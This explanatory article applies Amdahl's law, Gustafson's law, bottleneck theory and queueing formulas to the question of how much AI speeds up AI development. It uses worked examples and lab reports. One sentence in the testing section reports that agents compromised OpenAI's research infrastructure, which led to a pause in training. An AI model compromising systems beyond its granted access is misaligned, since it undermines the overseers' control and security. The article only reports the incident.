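# Amdahl's law and bottlenecks in AI development

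## How an AI model gets built

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole only as far as the remaining parts allow. People who study artificial intelligence now apply it to AI development because of a puzzle at the leading AI companies. AI systems write most of the code there, yet estimates of how much faster the companies' overall progress has become range from no significant change to about double. The low estimate is Google DeepMind's own, from October 2026. A month later, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The high estimate is for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic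 is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-specified tasks at around twice that of a year earlier.

A company can use AI heavily for coding and still see only modest overall gains, because building a better model requires a lot besides code. An engineer who finishes a program in an hour instead of a week may then wait a week for chips to run it on.

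### What a company spends

The most familiar input is human labour. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this labour between two jobs, which overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for the experiments, fix bugs, keep runs from crashing and assemble datasets.

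AI models are now built with AI labour as well as human labour. The AI labour comes mostly from coding agents, which are language models set up to write and run code, use other software and carry out tasks with many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent running time for every workday of human labour. The figure measures running time, so an agent's workday may produce more or less than a person's.

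Agents run on chips, so AI labour uses a third input, computing power, or compute. By August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day on agents, at the prices the company charges outside customers. Compute has two other uses. Research compute goes to experiments that test ideas, and training compute goes to training the model that the company will use or release. Largely the same chips can do either job, but not at the same time.

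Models also need data: text, code and images, plus practice tasks and people's ratings of answers.

Finally, building a model takes calendar time, which no company can buy. How much this matters depends on whether the work is limited by latency or throughput. Latency is the time one item takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of items finished per unit of time. Suppose a test of a model takes six hours on one group of chips. One group can finish four tests a day, and ten groups can finish forty. Throughput is ten times higher, but latency is still six hours, so a researcher who needs the result of each test before designing the next is no better off.

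### From an idea to a release

There is no standard list of the stages in building an AI model. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt by the research institute Epoch AI, sorts more than sixty tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI decided against arranging the tasks by the usual stages of a model's development, partly because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, occur in several stages. In real projects, stages overlap and teams return to earlier ones, but a single model still goes through a recognisable sequence.

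Building a model begins with an idea, such as a change to the network's structure or a new mixture of training text. People mostly choose which ideas to pursue. Agents can make suggestions, but at OpenAI, staff still set the research priorities and judge the ideas, and high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what the company's agents produce. Any number of researchers can explore ideas at the same time, but deciding which ideas should get a share of the chips is harder to divide among people, because somebody has to compare them.

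In the next step, agents write most of the code while engineers direct and review it. The work divides well among agents, and OpenAI finds that a growing number of its researchers run four or more at once. Results vary a lot by task, though. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that agents succeed without human help on only 25% of attempts to write inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. For assignments that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate was 46%, double the March figure, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

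The usual measure of this kind of help is uplift, meaning how many times more work a person or team completes with AI than without it. An engineer who fixes ten bugs a week alone and thirty with an agent has an uplift of 3 on that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that when the company polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was an uplift of about 4, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Uplift on one activity does not carry over to the whole job, let alone the whole company. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that the eightfold growth in Anthropic's code output does not mean eight times more research, because coding is only part of what researchers do.

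The code is then tested in small experiments. A researcher trains one small model with the proposed change and one without it, then compares the two, because testing every idea at full size would cost far too much. Promising changes move on to larger trials. Agents can launch and monitor these runs, and many can run in parallel if there is enough research compute. But when one test depends on the result of another, the two have to run in sequence. Toner and colleagues call this serial experimentation, and it is the stage at which latency starts to slow the work.

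Agents can sometimes handle this stage almost alone. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which a group of agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic puts into production.

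Interpreting the results is a separate stage, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and a good score can come from a bug. Agents can plot the graphs and draft the summary, but according to Anthropic, people are still better at deciding which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. A company can add more people to read the results, but whoever decides what goes into the next large model has to take in all their findings.

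Data preparation can go on alongside all of this. Staff and software collect material, throw out the junk and build practice tasks for later training. Language models already do much of the sorting and grading. At a workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, one employee of a leading AI company reported using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments, far more than one person could have made by hand. Data preparation is very easy to do in parallel, since processing one document rarely depends on processing another. Data from the outside world is slower to get because someone has to record it.

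The next stage is the large training run, which combines the winning ideas, the code and the data. During the run, a language model predicts the next word in a passage, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce it. Thousands of chips can share the passages within one step, but the steps have to run in order because each one starts from the parameters the last one left. Extra chips therefore shorten the run only until the work of a single step can't usefully be divided any further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) says that training a new generation of model could take months, and treats this as one of the two main obstacles to runaway progress. The other is that a fixed stock of chips limits parallel experiments.

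People have less to do during the training run than before it. Mostly, they watch for problems and fix them. OpenAI put its agents' success rate at monitoring runs at 79%, according to the EconoTimes report. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. By trying one setting at a time, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours, which Anthropic estimates would have taken a person two to three days. Quick repairs like this save days of lost training, but they don't shorten the time a run takes when nothing goes wrong.

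The run produces a model that can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Further training, called post-training, makes it more useful as one. In some of this training, people, or models standing in for them, rate answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Other post-training uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a test. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a process in which the model produces text leading to an answer, an automatic check marks the answer right or wrong, and the next stage of training favours the text that led to right answers. Both methods are forms of reinforcement learning. Thousands of attempts can run at once, but the rounds of training largely follow one another, and a round built on tasks that take an agent hours will itself take hours.

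Testing starts well before training ends. Staff and agents measure what the model can do and look for dangerous skills and unwanted behaviour. Separate tests can run at the same time, but a repair has to wait for the test that shows it is needed, and the retest has to wait for the repair. Findings can also halt earlier stages. In July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August, preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. Within a week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, and increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Moving chips to other models keeps them in use but does not recover the time that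 the delayed model loses.

People decide whether to release a model, and at OpenAI they also decide whether to scale a system up or pause it. After release, engineers have to keep the model running reliably for its users. Toner and colleagues found that a company's own staff have often been using the model for some time before its release to help build the next one.

### Measuring progress from one model to the next

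A company can improve its models by using more compute, as OpenAI did when it built GPT-3, which was basically a scaled-up GPT-2. It can also find better methods. Algorithmic progress means improvements that let developers reach a given capability with less training compute. Forethought collects estimates of its speed. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train a leading image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. For language models, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months.

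Effective compute combines the two sources of improvement:

E = A × C

Effective compute is C × A, where C is training compute and A is the accumulated gain from algorithmic progress since some starting date. A company that triples its training compute while its methods become twice as efficient has six times the effective compute. Companies use research compute to raise A. If A doubles every eight months, it grows eightfold in two years, so a company that bought no new chips could still train as though it had eight times as many. If algorithmic progress were twice as fast, the eightfold gain would take one year.

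This measure misses a good deal. The step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT came from adapting the model for conversation and giving it an easy interface, which is hard to express as a compute figure. Forethought suspects that such new capabilities have mattered more than efficiency. The eight-month estimate also leaves out most gains from post-training. Forethought settles on a doubling time of roughly six months, about midway between that estimate and a faster one for the cost of running models.

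### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of AI building better AI is much older than language models. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. In a passage that Salvaggio quotes, Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

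Good's argument is about design, which accounts for only some of the stages. Suppose a new generation of model takes a year, with six months of ideas and coding and another six of experiments, training and testing. A machine that did the first half instantly would cut the gap between generations to six months. A machine a thousand times cleverer might make each generation a bigger improvement, but the gap would stay at six months unless the machine also shortened the second half. Toner and colleagues call one version of this picture the "Amdahl's law model" of automated AI research, in which the activities that AI cannot automate set the pace and people stay closely involved. Forethought disputes that the second half must stay that long. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, and an AI that kept finding such algorithms could keep shortening that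 half.

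## Amdahl's law and what it assumes

If a machine instantly does work that used to take half of a job's total time, the whole job becomes only twice as fast. The general formula for this limit comes from adding up the time each part of the job takes.

Suppose a process takes time T. Part of it, a share p of the total, becomes s times faster, and everything else stays the same. The unchanged part takes (1 − p)T. The accelerated part used to take pT and now takes pT/s, so

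new time = (1 − p)T + pT/s

Speedup, written S, is the old time divided by the new time for the same work. Dividing T by the new time cancels the T and leaves

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The share p, called the accelerated fraction, is always a share of the original time. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero but 1 − p doesn't change, so S approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

| Accelerated fraction (p) | Speedup if that part is 10 times faster | Speedup if that part is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
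|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 16.81 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 50.25 | 100 |

If 50% of the work can be sped up, a tenfold improvement already achieves most of the maximum speedup. At 99%, even a hundredfold improvement achieves only about half of it, so the maximum is a poor guide to the actual speedup. A company that automated 99% of its work instead of 95% would raise its maximum speedup from 20 to 100. But if its AI systems were only ten times faster than people, its actual speedup would rise from 6.9 to 9.2.

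Most processes have more than two parts. Let fᵢ be the share of the original time that stage i takes, and sᵢ the number of times faster it becomes. Each stage now takes fᵢ/sᵢ of the old total, so

S = 1 / Σ(fᵢ/sᵢ)

where Σ means adding up over all the stages. A stage that stays the same has an sᵢ of 1, and a stage that gets slower has an sᵢ below 1. The overall speedup always lies between the smallest sᵢ and the largest. If every stage becomes ten times faster, so does the whole process, and the ceiling disappears because there is no unchanged part left.

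### A ten-week project

Take a research project that lasts ten weeks: four of coding, three of waiting for experiments, two of analysis and decisions, and one of review. An AI system then makes the coding ten times faster. Coding is 40% of the original time, so

S = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) = 1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56

The project now takes 6.4 weeks. The speedup can't exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so the team already has most of the benefit it can get from faster coding. Another tenfold improvement would cut coding from 0.4 weeks to 0.04, saving about a third of a week.

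Suppose the team then gets more chips and halves the wait for experiments. The formula for many stages gives

S = 1 / (0.4/10 + 0.3/2 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 1 / 0.49 ≈ 2.04

| Stage | Original | Coding 10 times faster | Experiment time also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 weeks (40%) | 0.4 weeks (6%) | 0.4 weeks (8%) |
| Waiting for experiments | 3 weeks (30%) | 3 weeks (47%) | 1.5 weeks (31%) |
| Analysis and decisions | 2 weeks (20%) | 2 weeks (31%) | 2 weeks (41%) |
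| Review | 1 week (10%) | 1 week (16%) | 1 week (20%) |
| Total | 10 weeks | 6.4 weeks | 4.9 weeks |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

Halving the experiment time saves 1.5 weeks whether the team does it before or after speeding up the coding. Before the coding speedup, it cuts the project from 10 weeks to 8.5, a speedup of 1.18. Afterward, it cuts the project from 6.4 weeks to 4.9, a speedup of 1.31. So the faster the coding gets, the larger the proportional gain from shortening the experiments.

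The calculation so far assumes that review still takes one week. If the AI-written code took twice as long to review, the project with fast coding would last 7.4 weeks instead of 6.4, and the speedup would fall from 1.56 to 1.35.

### A faster kernel in Gemini's training

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent in which Gemini models propose programs, automated tests score them, and the system uses the most promising ones to prompt the next round. One task was to speed up a kernel (a small routine that chips run over and over) that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's own training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide each multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

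Those two figures are enough to estimate the kernel's share of training time. If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, its share was 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. If it means that the kernel runs at 1.23 times its old speed, its time fell by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, and its share was about 5.3%. Alexander Novikov, a DeepMind researcher, told VentureBeat that the team had improved the kernel's "practical running time" by 23%, which favours the lower estimate. But the 1% is presumably rounded, and rounding alone would allow a share of anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

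The kernel accounts for 4% to 5% of training time, so even eliminating that time entirely would shorten training by only 4% to 5%. Still, 1% of the cost of training a large model is a lot of money. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. That percentage is far smaller than the kernel's 23% improvement, but it applies to Google's computing power as a whole.

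According to Google DeepMind, optimising a kernel used to take weeks of expert effort and now takes days of automated experiments. The same work therefore made kernel engineering several times faster but sped up the training run by a factor of only about 1.01. A claim that AI speeds up research means little unless it is clear which kind of speedup it refers to.

### What Amdahl argued in 1967

Gene Amdahl was a computer designer at IBM, best known for the System/360 family of mainframes. By the mid-1960s, some engineers had been arguing for years that single computers were near their limit and that further progress would require connecting many of them. IBM asked Amdahl to speak at a 1967 conference and compare a very fast single processor with the Illiac IV, a parallel machine that Daniel Slotnick had proposed.

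In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) based his case on the share of instructions in production runs that went to "data management housekeeping", which had been 40% for about ten years. This work seemed to be sequential by nature. Engineers might halve it on a machine dedicated to one purpose, but were highly unlikely to cut it to a third. Amdahl concluded that housekeeping alone would limit parallel machines to five to seven times the sequential rate.

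The formula reproduces these limits. Halving the housekeeping reduces it to 20% of the original work, so the limit is 1/0.2, or 5. Cutting it to a third reduces it to 13.3%, which gives a limit of 7.5. Without any cut, the limit would be 2.5. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

Besides housekeeping, parallel machines are slowed by the irregular boundaries and uneven materials of real physical problems, which make the work hard to divide evenly among processors. Amdahl thought these irregularities would slow a parallel machine by a further factor of about three to ten, compared with its performance on a regular version of the same problem.

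The 1967 paper contains no equations. Amdahl (2007) recalled in *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* that he gave the formula in his talk, where he used it to estimate the performance of an Illiac IV with 16 arithmetic units under a single instruction unit. In the symbols used here, the speedup was 1/((1 − p) + p/16). He remembered that nobody challenged the formula, though some people thought the range of p, which went up to only 50%, was a bit low. At 50%, 16 units give a speedup of about 1.9.

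Amdahl hadn't kept the slides, and accounts of the talk differ. According to a 2015 tribute in the supercomputing outlet HPCwire, the machine had 64 processors and a predicted speedup of two to four. The tribute also describes the formula as standard in engineering for a fixed-size job done at two speeds. Three years after the talk, Willis Ware printed the formula in a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and called it "Amdahl's law". Amdahl never used that name and regarded the formula as an upper limit for one kind of machine.

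The audience accepted the arithmetic in the original argument, but some of them disputed its estimate of how much work could run in parallel. An argument that uses the law to claim that AI progress is limited also combines arithmetic with an estimate of p. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the estimate needs its own evidence.

### When the workload grows

The ceiling of 1/(1 − p) depends on four assumptions:

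- The amount of work stays fixed.
- The stages run one after another.
- The shares of time are known in advance.
- Nobody redesigns the process.

John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories challenged the assumption of fixed work in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). He ran three engineering simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors and reported speedups of 1,021 for stress in a beam, 1,020 for surface waves and 1,016 for unstable fluid flow. The serial parts of these programs, which could not be divided among processors, took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time. With those percentages, Amdahl's formula seems to allow a speedup of only about 110 to 200.

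Gustafson explained the gap by pointing out that people who get a bigger computer rarely run the same problem on it. They use a finer grid or simulate more steps, sizing the problem so that the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel work grows with the number of processors, while serial work such as loading the program stays roughly the same.

This suggests holding the running time fixed and letting the work grow. Let N be the number of processors, and let r be the serial part's share of the time on the new, parallel machine. In one unit of time, the machine spends r on serial work and 1 − r on work that it spreads over N processors. A single processor would need r for the serial work and (1 − r)N for the rest, so

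scaled speedup = r + (1 − r)N = N − (N − 1)r

With 1,024 processors, the scaled speedup is about 1,020 when r is 0.4% and about 1,016 when r is 0.8%. For any fixed r below 1, it rises linearly with N. However, this speedup is relative to a hypothetical run. The researchers did about a thousand times as much work in the time they had, rather than cutting an existing job from 1,021 hours to one.

The team on the ten-week project could likewise keep its schedule and still spend four weeks coding, at ten times the old speed. It would then write as much code as it used to write in forty weeks. With the other six weeks of work unchanged, the project would have taken 46 weeks without AI, so the scaled speedup is 4.6. If the team instead used the same AI system to finish the original project sooner, the speedup would be 1.56.

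Amdahl's formula still holds for the larger project. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) shows that the two formulas are the same one with the serial share measured against different totals, and works through an example with these proportions. The stages other than coding take six weeks, which is 60% of the ten weeks under the new way of working but 13% of the 46 weeks under the old way. Amdahl's formula uses the second figure, and with p at 87% and s at 10 it gives a speedup of 4.6. The ceiling of 1.67 applies only to the small project. Gustafson's 0.4% to 0.8% likewise becomes 0.0004% to 0.0008% when measured against the time on one processor.

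It is less clear whether AI research can escape its ceilings this way. In Gustafson's simulations the serial part stayed about the same size as the problem grew. In a research project, ten times as much code will probably need more experiments and more review, which won't fit in the other six weeks.

The extra work also has to be worth doing. A finer grid makes a simulation more accurate, but extra code may add very little. Kwa suggests this as one possible reason why code output at Anthropic could overstate the gain in research, namely that AI may be speeding people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before and that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. At that value, the extra 36 weeks' worth of code in the ten-week example would equal 1.8 to 7.2 weeks of ordinary coding, and the scaled speedup would be about 1.2 to 1.7 instead of 4.6. At the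 low end, the team would do better to finish the original project in 6.4 weeks and start another.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, makes a related distinction between routine and novel work, modeling a task as a chain of decisions. An AI agent can predict what the person wants in routine decisions, but a person has to specify it in novel ones. The share of novel decisions corresponds to 1 − p, so if one decision in ten is novel, the maximum speedup is 10, however many agents the person has. Liang accepts that Gustafson's approach works for routine problems, because a company can take on more of them in the same time, but argues that it doesn't work for frontier research, because more of that work means more novel decisions. The model assumes that agents learn nothing during a task. Liang names such learning as the most likely way for the model's conclusions to fail, since it would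 shrink the novel share as the work went on.

### Overlap, uncertain shares and redesign

Amdahl's law adds up the times of the stages, which makes sense only if they run one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies the law to chip designs written by AI and notes that real projects are not serial, so their length depends on the longest chain of tasks that have to wait for each other. If a design would already be ready before its scheduled review, writing it faster does not shorten the project, although the formula predicts a gain. Engineers can also shorten a project without making any stage faster, by starting the checks while the design is still in progress.

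The formula also needs the share of time that a stage took before anything changed, and often nobody measured it. Suppose someone surveys the ten-week team after it has adopted AI. The team will truthfully report that coding takes 6% of its time. Using 6% as p gives a ceiling of 1.06 on the speedup. That is about right for what even faster coding could still add, but far too low as an estimate of what AI has already done, since the project now runs 1.56 times as fast as it did before.

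Errors in p also matter more as p gets close to 100%. Mistaking 40% for 45% moves the ceiling from 1.67 to 1.82, while mistaking 98% for 99% moves it from 50 to 100. Nobody can measure p to within a percentage point, so a forecast about nearly complete automation can be off by a factor of two.

Shi considers the serial share impossible to obtain in practice, even in computing, where programs can be timed exactly. Timing a program mixes communication and memory delays with the serial work. Counting instructions leaves those delays out, so the predicted speedup may never match the real one. Shi recommends using the times themselves instead of percentages.

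Redesigned work is harder to account for, because the formula compares the same steps at different speeds. Shi gives the example of a simple sorting method that needs up to n² comparisons for n items, or a million for a list of 1,000. If the list is split into ten lists of 100, each sorted by its own processor, each processor needs at most 10,000 comparisons. Splitting the list takes another 1,000 steps and merging the results at most 9,000, so the whole job takes the time of 20,000 steps. Ten processors therefore give a speedup of 50, while Amdahl's law allows at most ten.

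Most of that gain comes from the new method rather than the extra processors. One processor could sort the ten short lists in turn and finish in 110,000 steps, about a ninth of the original number. Compared with that, ten processors give a speedup of 5.5, which is well within the limit set by Amdahl's law.

AI companies care about the total gain, so a better method is as good as a faster one. A team that can write code with little effort might reorganise its experiments so that it needs fewer of them, or replace one input with another. Amdahl's paper does not rule this out. Amdahl wrote that engineers had overcome one obstacle after another, but that it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the current ones: "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks."

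Wang works through an example with made-up numbers. A change to a chip design takes 100 units of time: 20 for writing it, 10 for coordination and review, and 70 for checking that the chip still works. If writing becomes twenty times faster, the total falls to 81, a speedup of 1.23. If writing took no time at all, the speedup would be 1.25. If the engineers also keep a record of which checks depend on which parts of the design, they have to repeat only a quarter of the checking after a change. Maintaining the record takes 4 units, so the total becomes 1 + 10 + 4 + 17.5, or 32.5, and the speedup is 3.08.

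The engineers in this example save time by skipping checks they don't need, rather than by running any check faster. The formula for many stages can describe the result afterwards, by treating checking as four times faster and adding the 4 units of record-keeping, but nobody could have predicted it from the original shares. The benefit also depends on the edit. If it affects the whole chip, the engineers have to repeat every check and still spend the 4 units on record-keeping. The total is then 85 units and the speedup is 1.18, slightly worse than with faster writing alone.

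## Why the slowest stage moves and queues form behind it

Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes from start to finish. An AI company has many code changes and experiments under way at once, and when one leaves a stage, another can take its place. So the company cares about throughput as well as latency. If every project has to pass through every stage, the company can't finish more projects each week than the slowest stage can handle.

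Take a team whose programmers can prepare four experiments a week, whose chips can run six, and whose senior researchers can review the results of ten. The team finishes four a week. Suppose it then improves whichever stage is slowest, three times in a row:

| Situation | Coding capacity | Experiment capacity | Review capacity | Finished per week | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | Coding |
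| AI makes coding ten times faster | 40 | 6 | 10 | 6 | Experiments |
| The team doubles its chips | 40 | 12 | 10 | 10 | Review |
| The team doubles its reviewers | 40 | 12 | 20 | 12 | Experiments |

The tenfold improvement in coding raises output by only 50%. A 1.5-fold improvement would have had the same effect, because the chips can't run more than six experiments a week. The bottleneck then moves to review and back to experiments. By the end, the team finishes three times as much as it did at the start, and another tenfold improvement in coding would add nothing.

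Under Amdahl's law, speeding up any stage shortens the project. In the ten-week project, halving the wait for experiments saved a week and a half whether or not coding had already become faster. When the slowest stage limits output, the order of improvements matters. If the team had doubled its chips at the start, it would still have finished four experiments a week, because the programmers couldn't prepare any more. After the coding speedup, doubling the chips adds four experiments a week. A company that tried extra chips too early could easily conclude that it had no use for them.

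Speeding up a stage that isn't the bottleneck mostly produces unfinished work. If the programmers work at full speed after the coding speedup, they prepare 40 experiments a week but the chips run only six, so the backlog grows by 34 a week. After ten weeks it holds 340 experiments, more than a year's work for the chips. The team could instead prepare only six a week, which would leave 85% of its coding capacity idle without reducing output.

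Eliyahu Goldratt, an Israeli business consultant, built a management method on this idea, the theory of constraints. He introduced it in *The Goal*, a 1984 novel written with Jeff Cox about the manager of a troubled factory. Goldratt's advice is to find the constraint, get as much out of it as possible, run everything else at its pace, and only then spend money on enlarging it. If that works, another stage becomes the constraint and the manager has to start again. Habits that suited the old constraint can then get in the way. Keeping every programmer busy makes sense while coding is the slowest stage, but once experiments are slower, it only lengthens the queue of work waiting for them.

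The limit is this strict only when spare capacity at one stage can't be used at another. Suppose five engineers each work 40 hours a week, and a code change takes four hours to write and one to review. If four of them write and one reviews, they finish 40 changes a week. If AI makes writing ten times faster and they keep the same division of labour, they still finish 40, because the one reviewer can't review any more than that. If all five both write and review, each change takes 1.4 hours of work instead of five, and they finish about 143 a week, or 3.57 times as many. Amdahl's formula gives the same 3.57 when p is 80% and s is 10.

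Amdahl's law also describes throughput, provided that people can move to wherever there is work. In most companies, they can move to some stages but not others. An engineer who no longer needs to write code can review it, given enough experience, but can't make up for a shortage of chips.

### How long work waits

Comparing capacities doesn't show that delays at a stage start to build well before it is full. Two formulas from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explain why they do.

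The more general one is Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

L = λW

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, whether waiting or in progress, λ is the number that arrive per unit of time, and W is the average time each one spends there. If ten code changes a day arrive for review and each spends half a day there, an average of five are there at any moment. The law holds for almost any system in which departures keep up with arrivals over the long run, regardless of the order in which people do the work. A team with 60 changes open and 20 finished a day can therefore work out that the average change spends three days in review, without timing any of them.

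Little's law isn't enough to predict how W changes when more work arrives, because L changes too, so we also need a model of the queue. In the simplest model, the reviewers work as a single unit and take one change at a time. Changes arrive at random times but at a steady average rate, and most reviews are short while a few are very long. Let μ be the service rate, the number of changes the reviewers could finish per day if they were never idle. The average review then takes 1/μ days.

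A new change finds, on average, L others ahead of it. It waits for those and then has its own review, so

W = (L + 1)/μ

(One of the L may be partly finished, but in this model a review in progress has as long left, on average, as a fresh one, because a newcomer is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one.) Putting λW in place of L and solving for W gives

W = 1/(μ − λ)

or, in words, average time in the system = 1/(service rate − arrival rate).

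Suppose reviewers can handle 12 changes a day and receive 10. Each change spends an average of 1/(12 − 10), or half a day, waiting for or under review, so by Little's law an average of five changes are in review at a time. If faster coding raises arrivals to 11.5 a day, the average time rises to 1/(12 − 11.5), or two days, and the number in review rises to 23. The team finishes 15% more changes, but each one spends four times as long in review.

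| Changes arriving per day | Share of review capacity in use | Average time in review | Changes waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 0.17 days | 1 |
| 10 | 83% | 0.5 days | 5 |
| 11 | 92% | 1 day | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 days | 23 |
| 11.9 | 99% | 10 days | 119 |

At 12 or more arrivals a day there is no stable average, and the queue keeps growing.

Assuming an eight-hour day, the average review takes 40 minutes in every row of the table, so nobody is reviewing more slowly than before. With 11.5 arrivals a day, the average change also waits 15 hours and 20 minutes of working time. The reviewers are still idle 4% of the time, which seems odd when an average of 23 changes are waiting or under review.

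Changes wait because of uneven timing. If they arrived at exact intervals and every review took exactly 40 minutes, no change would ever wait, even at 11.5 a day. But when nothing arrives for two hours, the reviewers can't use that time to get ahead, and when six changes arrive together, five wait. A team with plenty of spare capacity soon clears the backlog, but at 96% of capacity the next cluster often arrives before the team catches up.

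Reviewers on a real team work separately, but that makes little difference when they are this busy. With three reviewers who can each handle four changes a day, the standard formula for several servers gives an average time to get through review of 0.6 days when 10 changes arrive a day and 2.1 days when 11.5 do. Unevenness in review times and arrivals matters more. If every review took the same time but changes still arrived at random, the average at 11.5 arrivals a day would be about one day instead of two. Coding agents could increase delays if engineers run several overnight and send all the results for review in the morning.

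A queue this close to capacity can take months to reach its long-run average, so a company that checks its review times two weeks after adopting AI may see only a fraction of the eventual delay.

A longer queue can also cancel most of the gain that Amdahl's law predicts for a single project. If other teams also produced code faster, and the resulting queue lengthened review in the ten-week project from one week to four, the speedup from faster coding would fall from 1.56 to 1.06.

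### Ways to shorten the queue

By the same arithmetic, a small increase in capacity can remove a large delay. Adding enough reviewers to handle 13.5 changes a day instead of 12, an eighth more, would bring the average back down from two days to half a day. But the added reviewers have to know the code well enough to judge it, and training them takes time from people who already know it.

A company could also send 1.5 fewer changes a day to review, which would have the same effect as adding the reviewers. This loses the gain from faster coding unless the company can tell which changes are worth least before reviewing them.

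Automated review helps to the extent that it reduces people's work. If an AI reviewer could handle one change in five on its own, people would receive 9.2 a day and the average time would fall to about a third of a day. The changes left for people may be the difficult ones, though, and then each review would take longer than 40 minutes. If the AI only adds comments and a person still reads every change, people still receive 11.5 a day.

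The easiest option is to check each change less thoroughly. Cutting a 40-minute review by four minutes raises the reviewers' capacity to 13.3 changes a day, which reduces the average time from two days to just over half a day. A team under pressure will find that hard to resist, and the harm only appears later. Suppose the shorter reviews let through one extra fault for every ten changes, and each repair needs its own review. Arrivals would then rise to about 12.8 a day and the average time to 1.8 days, close to the original two.

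### A conference with twice as many papers

Academic conferences have had to make these choices in public. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecasts 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list showed 1,665 in early November 2026, just after the deadline. The number under review may be somewhat lower, because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treat any paper without a video by 16 November as withdrawn.

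The programme committee attributes the problem to AI tools, which make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. Its 99 members would have almost 17 papers each even if every paper had only one reader. Unlike a team of code reviewers, they can't take longer to clear the queue, because STOC is due to tell authors the result on 1 February 2027. More papers therefore mean less attention for each one. The committee says it worries that a flood of submissions would make meaningful discussion of the papers impossible.

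Its rules, which it calls experiments, combine several of the remedies. No author may appear on more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, which is meant to discourage unfinished drafts. Public submissions also let reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality, though the committee expects the models to support reviewers' judgment rather than replace it. Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and watching a talk is much quicker than reading a long proof.

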